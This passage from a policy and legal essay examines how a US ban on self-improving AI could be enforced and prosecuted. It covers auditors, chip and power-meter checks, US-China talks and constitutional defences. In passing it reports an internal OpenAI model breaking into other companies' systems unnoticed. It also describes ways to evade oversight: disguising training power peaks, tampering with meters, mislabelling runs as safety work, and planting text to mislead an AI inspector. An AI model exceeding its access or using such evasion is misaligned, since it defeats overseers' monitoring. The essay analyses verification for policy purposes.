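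A product can also arouse suspicion if it is much better than the company's declared training could explain, but Heron 2 never becomes a product.

### From a first sign to proof

The first sign of Heron 2 would therefore most likely come from an employee. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, and Fist and colleagues think this could cover automated AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection nationally. An engineer can tell investigators where the logs are and what managers knew, which they could not learn from monitoring power use. But an engineer who worked on Heron 2 would be admitting to helping develop an unlawful system, so Congress would probably have to offer immunity from prosecution as well as protection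 against being fired.

An incident could also reveal the model, for example if Heron 2 broke into another company's computers. Fist and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal model had hacked other companies. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours and state whether it involved internal use. They would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

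Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, is closer to a ban on self-improvement in what it covers. It would require a report if an internal model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability" to materially accelerate or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" leaves a large gap, because engineers who use a model for research routinely give it instructions. Any reporting rule also depends on staff noticing the incident, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in for at least a week.

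Investigators with a credible tip could ask a court to order the company to hand over its records. For a breach of the pause, they would want the schedule that assigns chips to jobs, the training logs and the saved snapshots of the weights. If the schedule shows 23,000 H100s working for 100 days, the hardware could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations. If the logs show a trillion weights and 33 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula (six operations per weight per token) gives the same total. If the company falsified one set of records, it would still have to make its files consistent with the electricity bill, which someone else issues.

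This is good evidence of how much computation the company used. Investigators would still have to test Heron 2 to establish that it had a forbidden trait, and capability tests are uncertain. Fist and colleagues think limits may be enforceable at home today without new technology, because companies fear legal action. That seems right for compute limits, as long as somebody gives the government a reason to investigate.

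### METR's access to Anthropic

Auditors inside a company might find the training run without a tip. Nobody has yet tried this with a government inspector's powers, but METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a useful test of what inside auditors could learn.

METR had already run a smaller pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

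From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. It also told METR when models became available to most employees. An inspector enforcing a ban would need those dates, because they show when a model could have started helping to build its successor.

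METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. A company could hide a forbidden training run by labeling it safety research, so a government inspector would need the power to insist on that check.

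METR's team was small for the job, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August alone. METR could interview researchers and analyze summaries of the data, but it could not have checked more than a tiny part of what the agents did.

The public saw much less than METR did. Bot Mutiny lists what METR could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and people who fear self-improving AI should not want the details published either. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. As a partial safeguard, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material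 and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

Redaction would matter less if the auditors worked for the government, as they would under Khanna's plan, because the agency could read everything and publish a summary. Those auditors would need, more than METR does, the power to demand records. In September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies' employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

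The criticism of METR's independence looks weaker since November, when METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. A member of the team also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But SE Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. METR noted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. A bank examiner doesn't have that worry because the bank can't send the examiner away.

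The terms for outside evaluators have improved somewhat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, was an earlier type of review based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not remove anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and described arrangements with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require redactions.

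On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. When access is voluntary, each company decides how much to give, and a company with something to hide would presumably give the least.

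Even auditors with full access depend on the company's own monitoring, because they would miss anything an agent did without leaving a trace in the logs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR hasn't verified that.

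### Checks on chips and data centers

An alternative is to check the computation itself, so that nobody has to trust the company's records or see its secrets. Fist and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- Meters in a data center record limited information, such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure features in the chips confirm certain facts about how the owner uses them. Nvidia's chips already have a limited version.
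- Spot checks repeat a small sample of the computation and compare the results with what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system reads confidential records, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Metering works because pretraining and ordinary use draw power differently. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, which produces large peaks in power use, while chips that answer customers' questions tend to use less power and use it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that inspectors could easily tell the two apart if the operator didn't try to disguise them. It is not yet clear whether inspectors could catch an operator determined to cheat. Heron's makers might spread out the peaks or tamper with the meter, though disguising the work would probably take extra time and computing power.

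Spot checks, like tax audits, can make cheating risky without covering everything. If Heron 2's secret training takes up 6% of a data center's computation and inspectors repeat 50 equal-sized pieces of the center's work, chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.94^50) of picking at least one piece of that training. This assumes that the company can't keep the training out of the sample and that inspectors recognize the mismatch.

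None of these technologies is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them, and most of the promising ideas have never become working prototypes. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, therefore propose an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI and industry would lead together. It would decide which facts about AI computing people need to verify and by when, and it would fund research. It would also lend equipment to researchers, who need the help because a single rack-sized system can cost over $3 million and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

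The consortium would also run a contest between teams that each control a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not pretrain them, and could win prizes either for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because an inspection method needs to work on operators who are trying to evade it. Fist and colleagues concede that no contest could match what a major government would do to evade a real agreement.

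They also want the consortium to coordinate a fully verifiable data center to show that meters, chip features and other checks can work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. During the demonstration, intelligence agencies would look for ways around the checks. They expect to need a series of pilot projects before the design works.

Verifying known data centers would not reveal secret ones. Fist and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power, using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip shipments. Governments have long used intelligence similarly to support nuclear inspections.

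### Why self-improvement is harder to detect

A secret training run on the scale of Heron 2 uses thousands of chips for months, but a company can make much of the progress in AI research with far smaller experiments, such as testing a new training method on a small model. An experiment that takes 10^21 operations would run for about 17 hours on 16 H100s. Heron could design and run 400 of these, for a total of 4 × 10^23 operations. Even if the law counted them together, that would be 4% of the threshold in S. 5493.

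AI help makes such experiments more common without making any of them unusual. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try many more. An investigator who saw a laboratory's experiments triple in a year couldn't infer from the increase alone that AI was leading the research.

Spot checks work poorly here too. If Heron's experiments make up 0.1% of the computation at a site, 50 random checks have only about a 5% chance of including one. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. Even then, they would find a small model in training, which might be legal. The computation would look the same whether Heron or a person had thought of the experiment.

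The rest of Heron's research consists of reading results and writing code. Inspectors could not use power readings to distinguish this from the work Heron does for customers, such as fixing a bank's payroll software. They would have to read employees' instructions, the code Heron submitted and the discussions in which someone chose the next experiment. METR's assessment shows that outsiders can learn a good deal from such material, but its wide range of estimates also shows that a company would have a lot of room to dispute a finding.

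Better records would narrow that range. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute they use for AI-designed experiments and how much for human-designed ones, and how often people review each type of task. However, they oppose requiring this by law. A ban based on the share of research that AI leads could hardly rely on voluntary disclosure, because the main evidence of a breach would have to come from the companies suspected of it.

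| Source of evidence | Secret large training run | AI-led research | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Can reveal it and say who knew | Can say who really makes decisions | Usable now, with incomplete protection |
| Incident report | Helps only if something goes wrong | Helps only if something goes wrong | Some state rules; federal bills pending |
| Embedded auditors | Can confirm it from logs | Can estimate AI's share | Voluntary pilots |
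| Power meters | Can detect it unless disguised | Little use | Early research |
| Spot checks | Good chance of finding it | Can't establish who led the work | Early research |
| Secure chip features | Could confirm what the chips ran | Little use | Limited versions exist |
| AI inspector | Could search records for it | Could search records for it | Early research; a company might trick it |

The AI inspector is the only new technology in the table that might help much in detecting self-improvement, because it could read millions of messages without revealing them to anyone. But the company would control the messages and could plant text to mislead the inspector. Some rules may be impossible to verify. Fist and colleagues give the example of an agreement that allows reinforcement learning only if its aim is to make models safer. A rule that depends on who had an idea could be nearly as hard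 to verify.

### Developers outside US reach

American investigators can't order a Chinese laboratory to hand over its logs, so they would have to rely on intelligence. Fist and colleagues recommend that agencies collect more of it on Chinese AI companies and their executives, suppliers and regulators. Agencies might learn of a large data center or a planned training run. They are much less likely to learn what share of a Chinese company's research is led by AI, since even a team based inside Anthropic found that hard to work out.

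Based on past trends, Fist and colleagues put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. In August they estimated that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Restrictions on American models would therefore reduce the risk only temporarily. Fist and colleagues were less certain whether Chinese developers would publish such a model's weights, as they often have.

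If they did, a ban on possession would be very hard to enforce. At two bytes per weight, a model of Heron's size takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Three H100s have enough memory to hold it, so a small company could run it in a back room without the developer ever knowing. Investigators would have a better chance of catching someone who used thousands of copies to do AI research, because that person would need thousands of chips and would probably have to rent them. Cloud companies could look for such customers, provided the customers used American clouds.

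Developers could also move abroad. If Heron's makers rented a data center in another country and trained Heron 2 there, their American staff, bank records and investors would still leave evidence in the United States. A new company founded abroad by people who had left Heron's makers would leave much less. It would still need advanced chips, so Fist and colleagues' proposals to close gaps in chip export controls would help in both cases. But new controls can't remove the many chips that foreign data centers have already bought.

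### The argument about losing the lead

Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" in AI and was "going to keep it that way", according to Roll Call. ITIF made a similar argument against the Sanders-Casar proposal, saying it would give China the lead. Both treat AI as a race in which an American ban would stop the United States but not China.

How much ground the United States would lose in a pause depends on the pause's length and on how far Chinese progress relies on American work. If the lead is eight months and American companies stop for a year while Chinese ones continue at the same speed, the Americans end up four months behind. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, because those models would no longer be improving. S. 5493 would also ban possessing systems with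 listed traits, which could force American companies to delete models they already have while their Chinese competitors kept theirs. If the bill is read that way, the United States could lose its lead as soon as the ban took effect.

Sanders's answer, which he gave to reporters, is that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, so the race is a poor reason to hurry. This argument is good for superintelligence if one accepts its premise, but it is much weaker for the precursor traits. A model that is good at hacking can be very useful to the government that controls it, so a country that gives one up while its rival keeps one loses something valuable.

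Sanders and Casar also want international agreements against superintelligence, but their domestic pause wouldn't wait for one. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with China "on basic inspections and safety standards". According to Stan, Khanna's plan would also have the administration seek enforceable agreements and aim export controls at China and other rivals, to discourage them from developing dangerous systems.

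Export controls can slow a country's AI development without its consent, which makes them useful until there is an agreement. They could also make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials may see a proposal to limit AI as another attempt to keep China behind. An agreement would also need inspections that both the US and Chinese governments trusted. Fist and colleagues suggest that American involvement in developing the inspection technology might reduce foreign confidence in it. Ideally, they would let other governments take part or at least watch, but they think speed probably matters more.

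### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on November 19. After the Washington meeting, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the result as an agreement on an AI safety channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports a more modest result, that the two sides agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that there were "no specific new AI developments". China could use such a channel to warn Washington that a Chinese model had escaped onto the internet, but the channel wouldn't reveal a Chinese training run that went as planned.

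The leaders also differed widely on regulation. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. According to CBS News, the White House said the two had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If negotiators adopted that usage, they would need another term for what Sanders wants to ban, because an agreement against "super intelligence" might seem to cover all AI, including existing chatbots.

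The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he didn't explain what it meant. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

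The most specific commitment concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury Secretary, both leaders want humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The commitment has little bearing on a ban on superintelligence, because a country could honor it and still let its laboratories automate all of their AI research.

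Neither summit led to an announced limit on training or to the inspections Khanna had asked for. Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of verifying an agreement. If the two governments wanted a reliable agreement before the verification technology was ready, they would probably have to let each other inspect data centers on a large scale or shut some down.

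## How a prosecution would fare in court

Suppose S. 5493 is law, and prosecutors charge an AI company and its research director with possessing a system that has the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The system, Heron, writes most of the company's code, proposes about a third of its experiments and runs them with little supervision.

The charge is possession because the company finished Heron before the law took effect. The Constitution bars ex post facto laws, so Congress can't punish training that was legal at the time. Keeping Heron after the law took effect is a new act, and courts have allowed similar prosecutions of people with felony convictions who kept guns they had bought before Congress barred them from having any.

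An AI company might challenge the constitutionality of a ban before being indicted, which federal courts allow if the company faces a credible threat of prosecution. But since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, a judge can usually block a federal policy only for the parties who sued. Rivals that stayed out of the case could still be prosecuted until a higher court ruled.

### Vagueness

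A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The leading case is *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it left each officer to decide what identification was good enough.

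Heron's makers could similarly argue that the law allows selective enforcement. If every frontier lab uses AI heavily in its research, officials could charge a company that had annoyed the president and leave its rivals alone. They could also argue that the word "greatly" gave them no fair warning, because an engineer can't tell from it whether making research 1.4 times as fast is a crime.

Prosecutors would reply that criminal laws often depend on matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, although businesses had to judge for themselves when a restraint on trade became unreasonable. The word "greatly" alone is therefore unlikely to get the charge dismissed. It might still lead to an acquittal, because prosecutors must prove the acceleration beyond a reasonable doubt. If experts' estimates for Heron ranged as widely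 as METR's did for Anthropic, from 1.1 to 2.9, a careful juror might well have such a doubt.

"Could lead to" is more vulnerable because of *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Federal law set a 15-year minimum sentence for people caught with a gun after three violent felonies, and it counted as violent any felony that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Instead of looking at what the defendant had done, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the earlier crime and then decide whether that case was risky enough. The Supreme Court held that these uncertainties together made the clause void, but said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

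Likewise, a court applying "could lead to" would have to imagine a series of later models that might end in superintelligence. It would then have to decide how likely that outcome must be, with no minimum probability to guide it. If prosecutors charged a company over an unlisted characteristic, such as a better memory, the charge would probably fail under *Johnson*.

Automating research is on the list, however, so prosecutors could say that Congress had already decided it could lead to superintelligence. They would then have to prove only that the AI had that trait. They could also ask the court to limit the definition to the six listed traits. Similarly, in the 2010 case of Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of Enron, the Supreme Court narrowed a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks instead of striking it down, and held that Skilling's conduct fell outside it.

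The remaining issue is the ambiguity of "automate". The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, supports the narrow reading, on which a model must take over the whole process. A company whose model ran all its research would be guilty on either reading. A vagueness defense would be unlikely to succeed for that company, because the Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that it is vague for others. Heron's makers are in a better position because people still make most of their decisions. Vagueness is probably their strongest constitutional defense, though a court is more likely to read the trait narrowly than to strike down the law.

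The summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 includes the words "can easily be modified", which would matter only in a case about superintelligence itself. Gun law contains similar language. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a parts kit could count as a firearm because someone could readily convert it into one. A person who had never seen one such kit had built a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Judges could also ask how much time, equipment and skill it would take to modify an AI model. But the gun builder could follow online instructions for making something that others had already made. Nobody has made a superintelligent system, so experts would be guessing whether a few more weeks of training would produce one.

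### Whether agency rules could cure the vagueness

The new department could issue a rule that a model counts as automating research when it leads at least half of a developer's research tasks. Companies would then know what the law covered, and prosecutors would have less freedom to choose their targets. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's licensing rules for shops that sold drug equipment. The Court noted that businesses can often ask officials what a law means, and that the village could still narrow its rules by regulation.

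A rule wouldn't help prosecutors with conduct that happened before it was published. The department might also lack the power to write it. Roll Call reports that the department's rules must cover developers' plans and final approvals, but defining the precursor traits is a separate matter. Courts don't defer to the government's reading of a criminal statute, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they have interpreted other statutes independently too. A judge could therefore read "automate" differently and ignore the 50% line.

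Congress could avoid this problem by expressly letting the department define the traits, as it has done for drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a couple who had made a drug called Euphoria, which officials had temporarily added to the list of illegal substances. Congress had set the penalties and told officials what to consider before adding a drug, such as the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. A similar provision in S. 5493 would greatly weaken the vagueness defense in later cases.

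### What recklessness requires

The research director might say that she never meant to break the law, but, as Reason complains, recklessness would be enough to convict her.

Under the usual definition, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. They must be aware of the risk, so someone who should have noticed it but didn't is only negligent.

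The outcome would depend mainly on which risk prosecutors must prove the director disregarded. If it is a danger to humanity, they will struggle, because she can say she thought Heron was safe and call experts who agree. If it is only the risk that Heron could automate research, they can nearly prove that she knew it could, which is more than recklessness requires, because she watched Heron do much of that research. Courts usually apply the required state of mind to the facts that make the conduct criminal, which here means Heron's ability to automate research. She could still claim that she thought "automate" meant full automation, but a mistake about what a criminal law means is rarely a defense.

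Prosecutors would have a harder case if the system's ability was hidden. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. Its owner said it had never done so while he had it. The law didn't specify a state of mind, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. S. 5493 specifies recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge, but a director whose tests had found no sign of a trait would still have a good defense.

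The company is easier to convict than the director because it is responsible for what its employees do in their jobs, while she can go to prison only for risks she herself was aware of. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court also let a jury add together what different employees knew. If one engineer had seen Heron plan experiments and another had seen it run them, prosecutors could argue that the company knew both. Some other courts have been wary of this theory, especially where nobody in the company had a guilty state of mind.

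*Reason*'s objection is weaker if it means that recklessness is too low a standard for a serious crime. Federal law punishes tampering with consumer products in reckless disregard of the danger to others with up to ten years in prison, even if nobody gets hurt. But that law also requires extreme indifference to the risk, and tampering is plainly wrong. S. 5493 would combine recklessness with an unclear trait and twice the maximum sentence. The Supreme Court has said that requiring knowledge can make a law less vague, because people who know what they are doing are less likely to break it by accident. Requiring only recklessness provides less of that protection. Congress could require knowledge for prison and only recklessness for fines. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases," so the bill may already do something like this.

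### Safety reports as evidence

Suppose a company forecast in January gave Heron a 70% chance of being able to run experiments by June. A test in March confirmed that it could, and the director received both by email and replied. Prosecutors would show the jury the forecast, the test and her reply. Hearsay rules wouldn't keep out the company's own statements, since a party's statements are generally admissible against it. Corporations also have no right against self-incrimination, so a court could order the company to produce its files, though the director herself could refuse to testify.

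Companies have already published evidence of this kind. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August would help prosecutors prove both the trait and the company's awareness of it, as would its statement to investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. General warnings would be less useful, because a fear about the whole industry is poor evidence of what one model can do. For example, Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who backs the bill, told Cappelletti that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

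Convictions on such evidence would discourage companies from testing or keeping records. But executives couldn't safely stop testing altogether, because courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Prosecutors could still obtain test scores that a company had sent through its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts.

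Environmental law offers a better model. Under a policy dating from 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, usually within 60 days. Repeat offenders and companies that caused serious harm don't qualify. The policy doesn't bind the Justice Department, so Congress would do better to write any similar protection for AI developers into the statute.

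### Code as speech

Heron's makers could also argue that a model is code, that code is speech, and that Congress can't make it a crime to possess speech. This argument comes from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website.

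Two challenges to federal export rules on encryption software succeeded at least in part. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that the rules' licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* isn't binding anywhere. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in four Midwestern and Southern states. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it also said the government may regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason, and it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules met that standard.

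Heron's training program fits *Junger* well, since people wrote it and other programmers can learn from it. The weights fit much less well, because they are 100 billion numbers that an algorithm set, and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. The company could respond that researchers learn a lot by studying weights, and that Heron's answers are themselves speech, which customers have a right to hear. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, though other courts may disagree.

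Even if weights count as speech, the government would probably win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did to a DVD. Prosecutors would say that S. 5493 likewise targets what Heron does in a laboratory. They could also cite the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in January 2025 to uphold a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, and the government's case relied largely on a prediction about what China might do with their data, which the justices accepted as reasonable.

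Free speech is therefore a weak defense to this charge. It would be stronger if prosecutors charged someone with publishing a scientific paper about Heron, or relied on the trait of deceiving humans. That trait depends on the content of a model's output and whether it is true, and the First Amendment protects many false statements. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

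### How much Congress may leave to the department

Only Congress can make federal law, so a statute that gives an agency power must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down statutes for lacking one was 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to reject such a challenge to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service.

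This defense would barely affect the case against Heron's makers, because Congress itself wrote the ban on precursor traits. It would matter more if prosecutors charged a company with selling advanced AI without a charter, which Stan reports companies would need after the pause. The company could argue that Congress gave the department control of an entire industry with little guidance beyond an instruction to keep it safe. It would probably lose under current precedent, since the Court has allowed agencies to regulate broadcasting "in the public interest". But three justices dissented in 2025, and the case would appeal to them because the department could decide both who works in AI and what counts as a crime.

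The Court has also required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it used that doctrine to reject a plan to move power generation away from coal. S. 5493 gives the department express authority over advanced AI, so the doctrine wouldn't stop it from issuing charters. But it might stop the department from using vague words in the statute to regulate small models or ordinary software.

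### Destroying a model without paying for it

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a California family objected to a program requiring them to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the rule covers raisins as well as land. Heron's weights are probably property too, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

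The government would reply that it doesn't have to buy things to ban them. After Kansas banned alcohol, the brewer Peter Mugler said his $10,000 brewery was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed him nothing. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying the owners what the cedars were worth. An order to delete Heron resembles these cases more than it resembles *Horne*, because officials don't want to use Heron themselves.

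Bump stocks, which make a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, are the closest recent example. In 2018 the government classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. An appeals court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Congress had banned new machine guns long before the owners bought the devices, so the court reasoned that they had never had a secure right to keep them. The Supreme Court later held that bump stocks weren't machine guns. Under the reasoning in *McCutchen*, a company that trained a forbidden model after S. 5493 became law would have almost no claim to compensation. Heron's makers finished their model while it was legal, so their claim is more plausible, though they would probably still lose under *Mugler*.

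In any case, Heron's makers would be asking for money, which is no defense to a criminal charge. Courts generally won't stop the government from taking property as long as the owners can sue for compensation afterwards. If the makers won, they would receive roughly what Heron was worth before the ban, which could be far more than the $19 million or so that training it would have cost at DeepSeek's prices. Congress could settle the matter by offering to pay for existing models, which would be expensive but would give companies a reason to declare them.

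The "corporate death penalty" might be harder for the government to defend. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government confiscate $357,144 from a man whose only crime was failing to report that he was taking it out of the country. A company facing dissolution over a model that had harmed no one could raise the same objection, but the Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations.

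### The comparison with nuclear weapons law

In their September summary, Sanders and Casar described a maximum of 20 years in prison as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The main offenses under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main law on the subject, carry quite different penalties.

| Offense under the Atomic Energy Act | Required state of mind | Prison term |
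|---|---|---|
| Helping to develop, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Possessing or transferring plutonium or enriched uranium without a license | Willful | Up to 10 years |
| Building or running a reactor or enrichment plant without a license | Willful | Up to 10 years |
| Disclosing secret nuclear data | Reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Up to 10 years |

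The last three can bring a life sentence if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The sponsors' figure is below the minimum for developing a weapon and double the usual maximum for the rest. It matches the 20-year maximum in a different statute for helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons program. "Similar" is fair as a rough description of how seriously the law treats nuclear weapons, but it leaves out that prosecutors must prove more than recklessness for each of these offenses.

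Most of the Act also depends on things that inspectors can identify. A laboratory can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, and a reactor is hard to mistake for anything else. The definition of an atomic weapon depends partly on purpose, but it still requires a physical device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or the development of one. A similar definition in S. 5493 wouldn't cover Heron, because its principal purpose is ordinary programming.

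The Atomic Energy Act controls information as well as materials such as plutonium, and its rules on information have caused the most constitutional trouble. Those rules cover almost anything about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other people published similar material. A prosecution over information an AI model contains or can derive would be closer to that case than to one over stolen plutonium.

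The Act also treats materials with peaceful uses differently from weapons. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so companies can possess it with a license. S. 5493 would impose an absolute ban on models that can automate research, as the Act does on nuclear weapons, although those models might also speed up research on medicines or AI safety. A law closer to the Act would license these models and keep the absolute ban for superintelligence.

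Congress also let nuclear regulators add to the list of controlled materials. They must find that a new material can release substantial amounts of atomic energy and that controlling it serves national security. The president must agree in writing, and Congress then has 30 days to review the decision before it takes effect. If S. 5493 let its department add named tests and passing scores in the same way, a developer could learn from a published list whether keeping its model was a crime.
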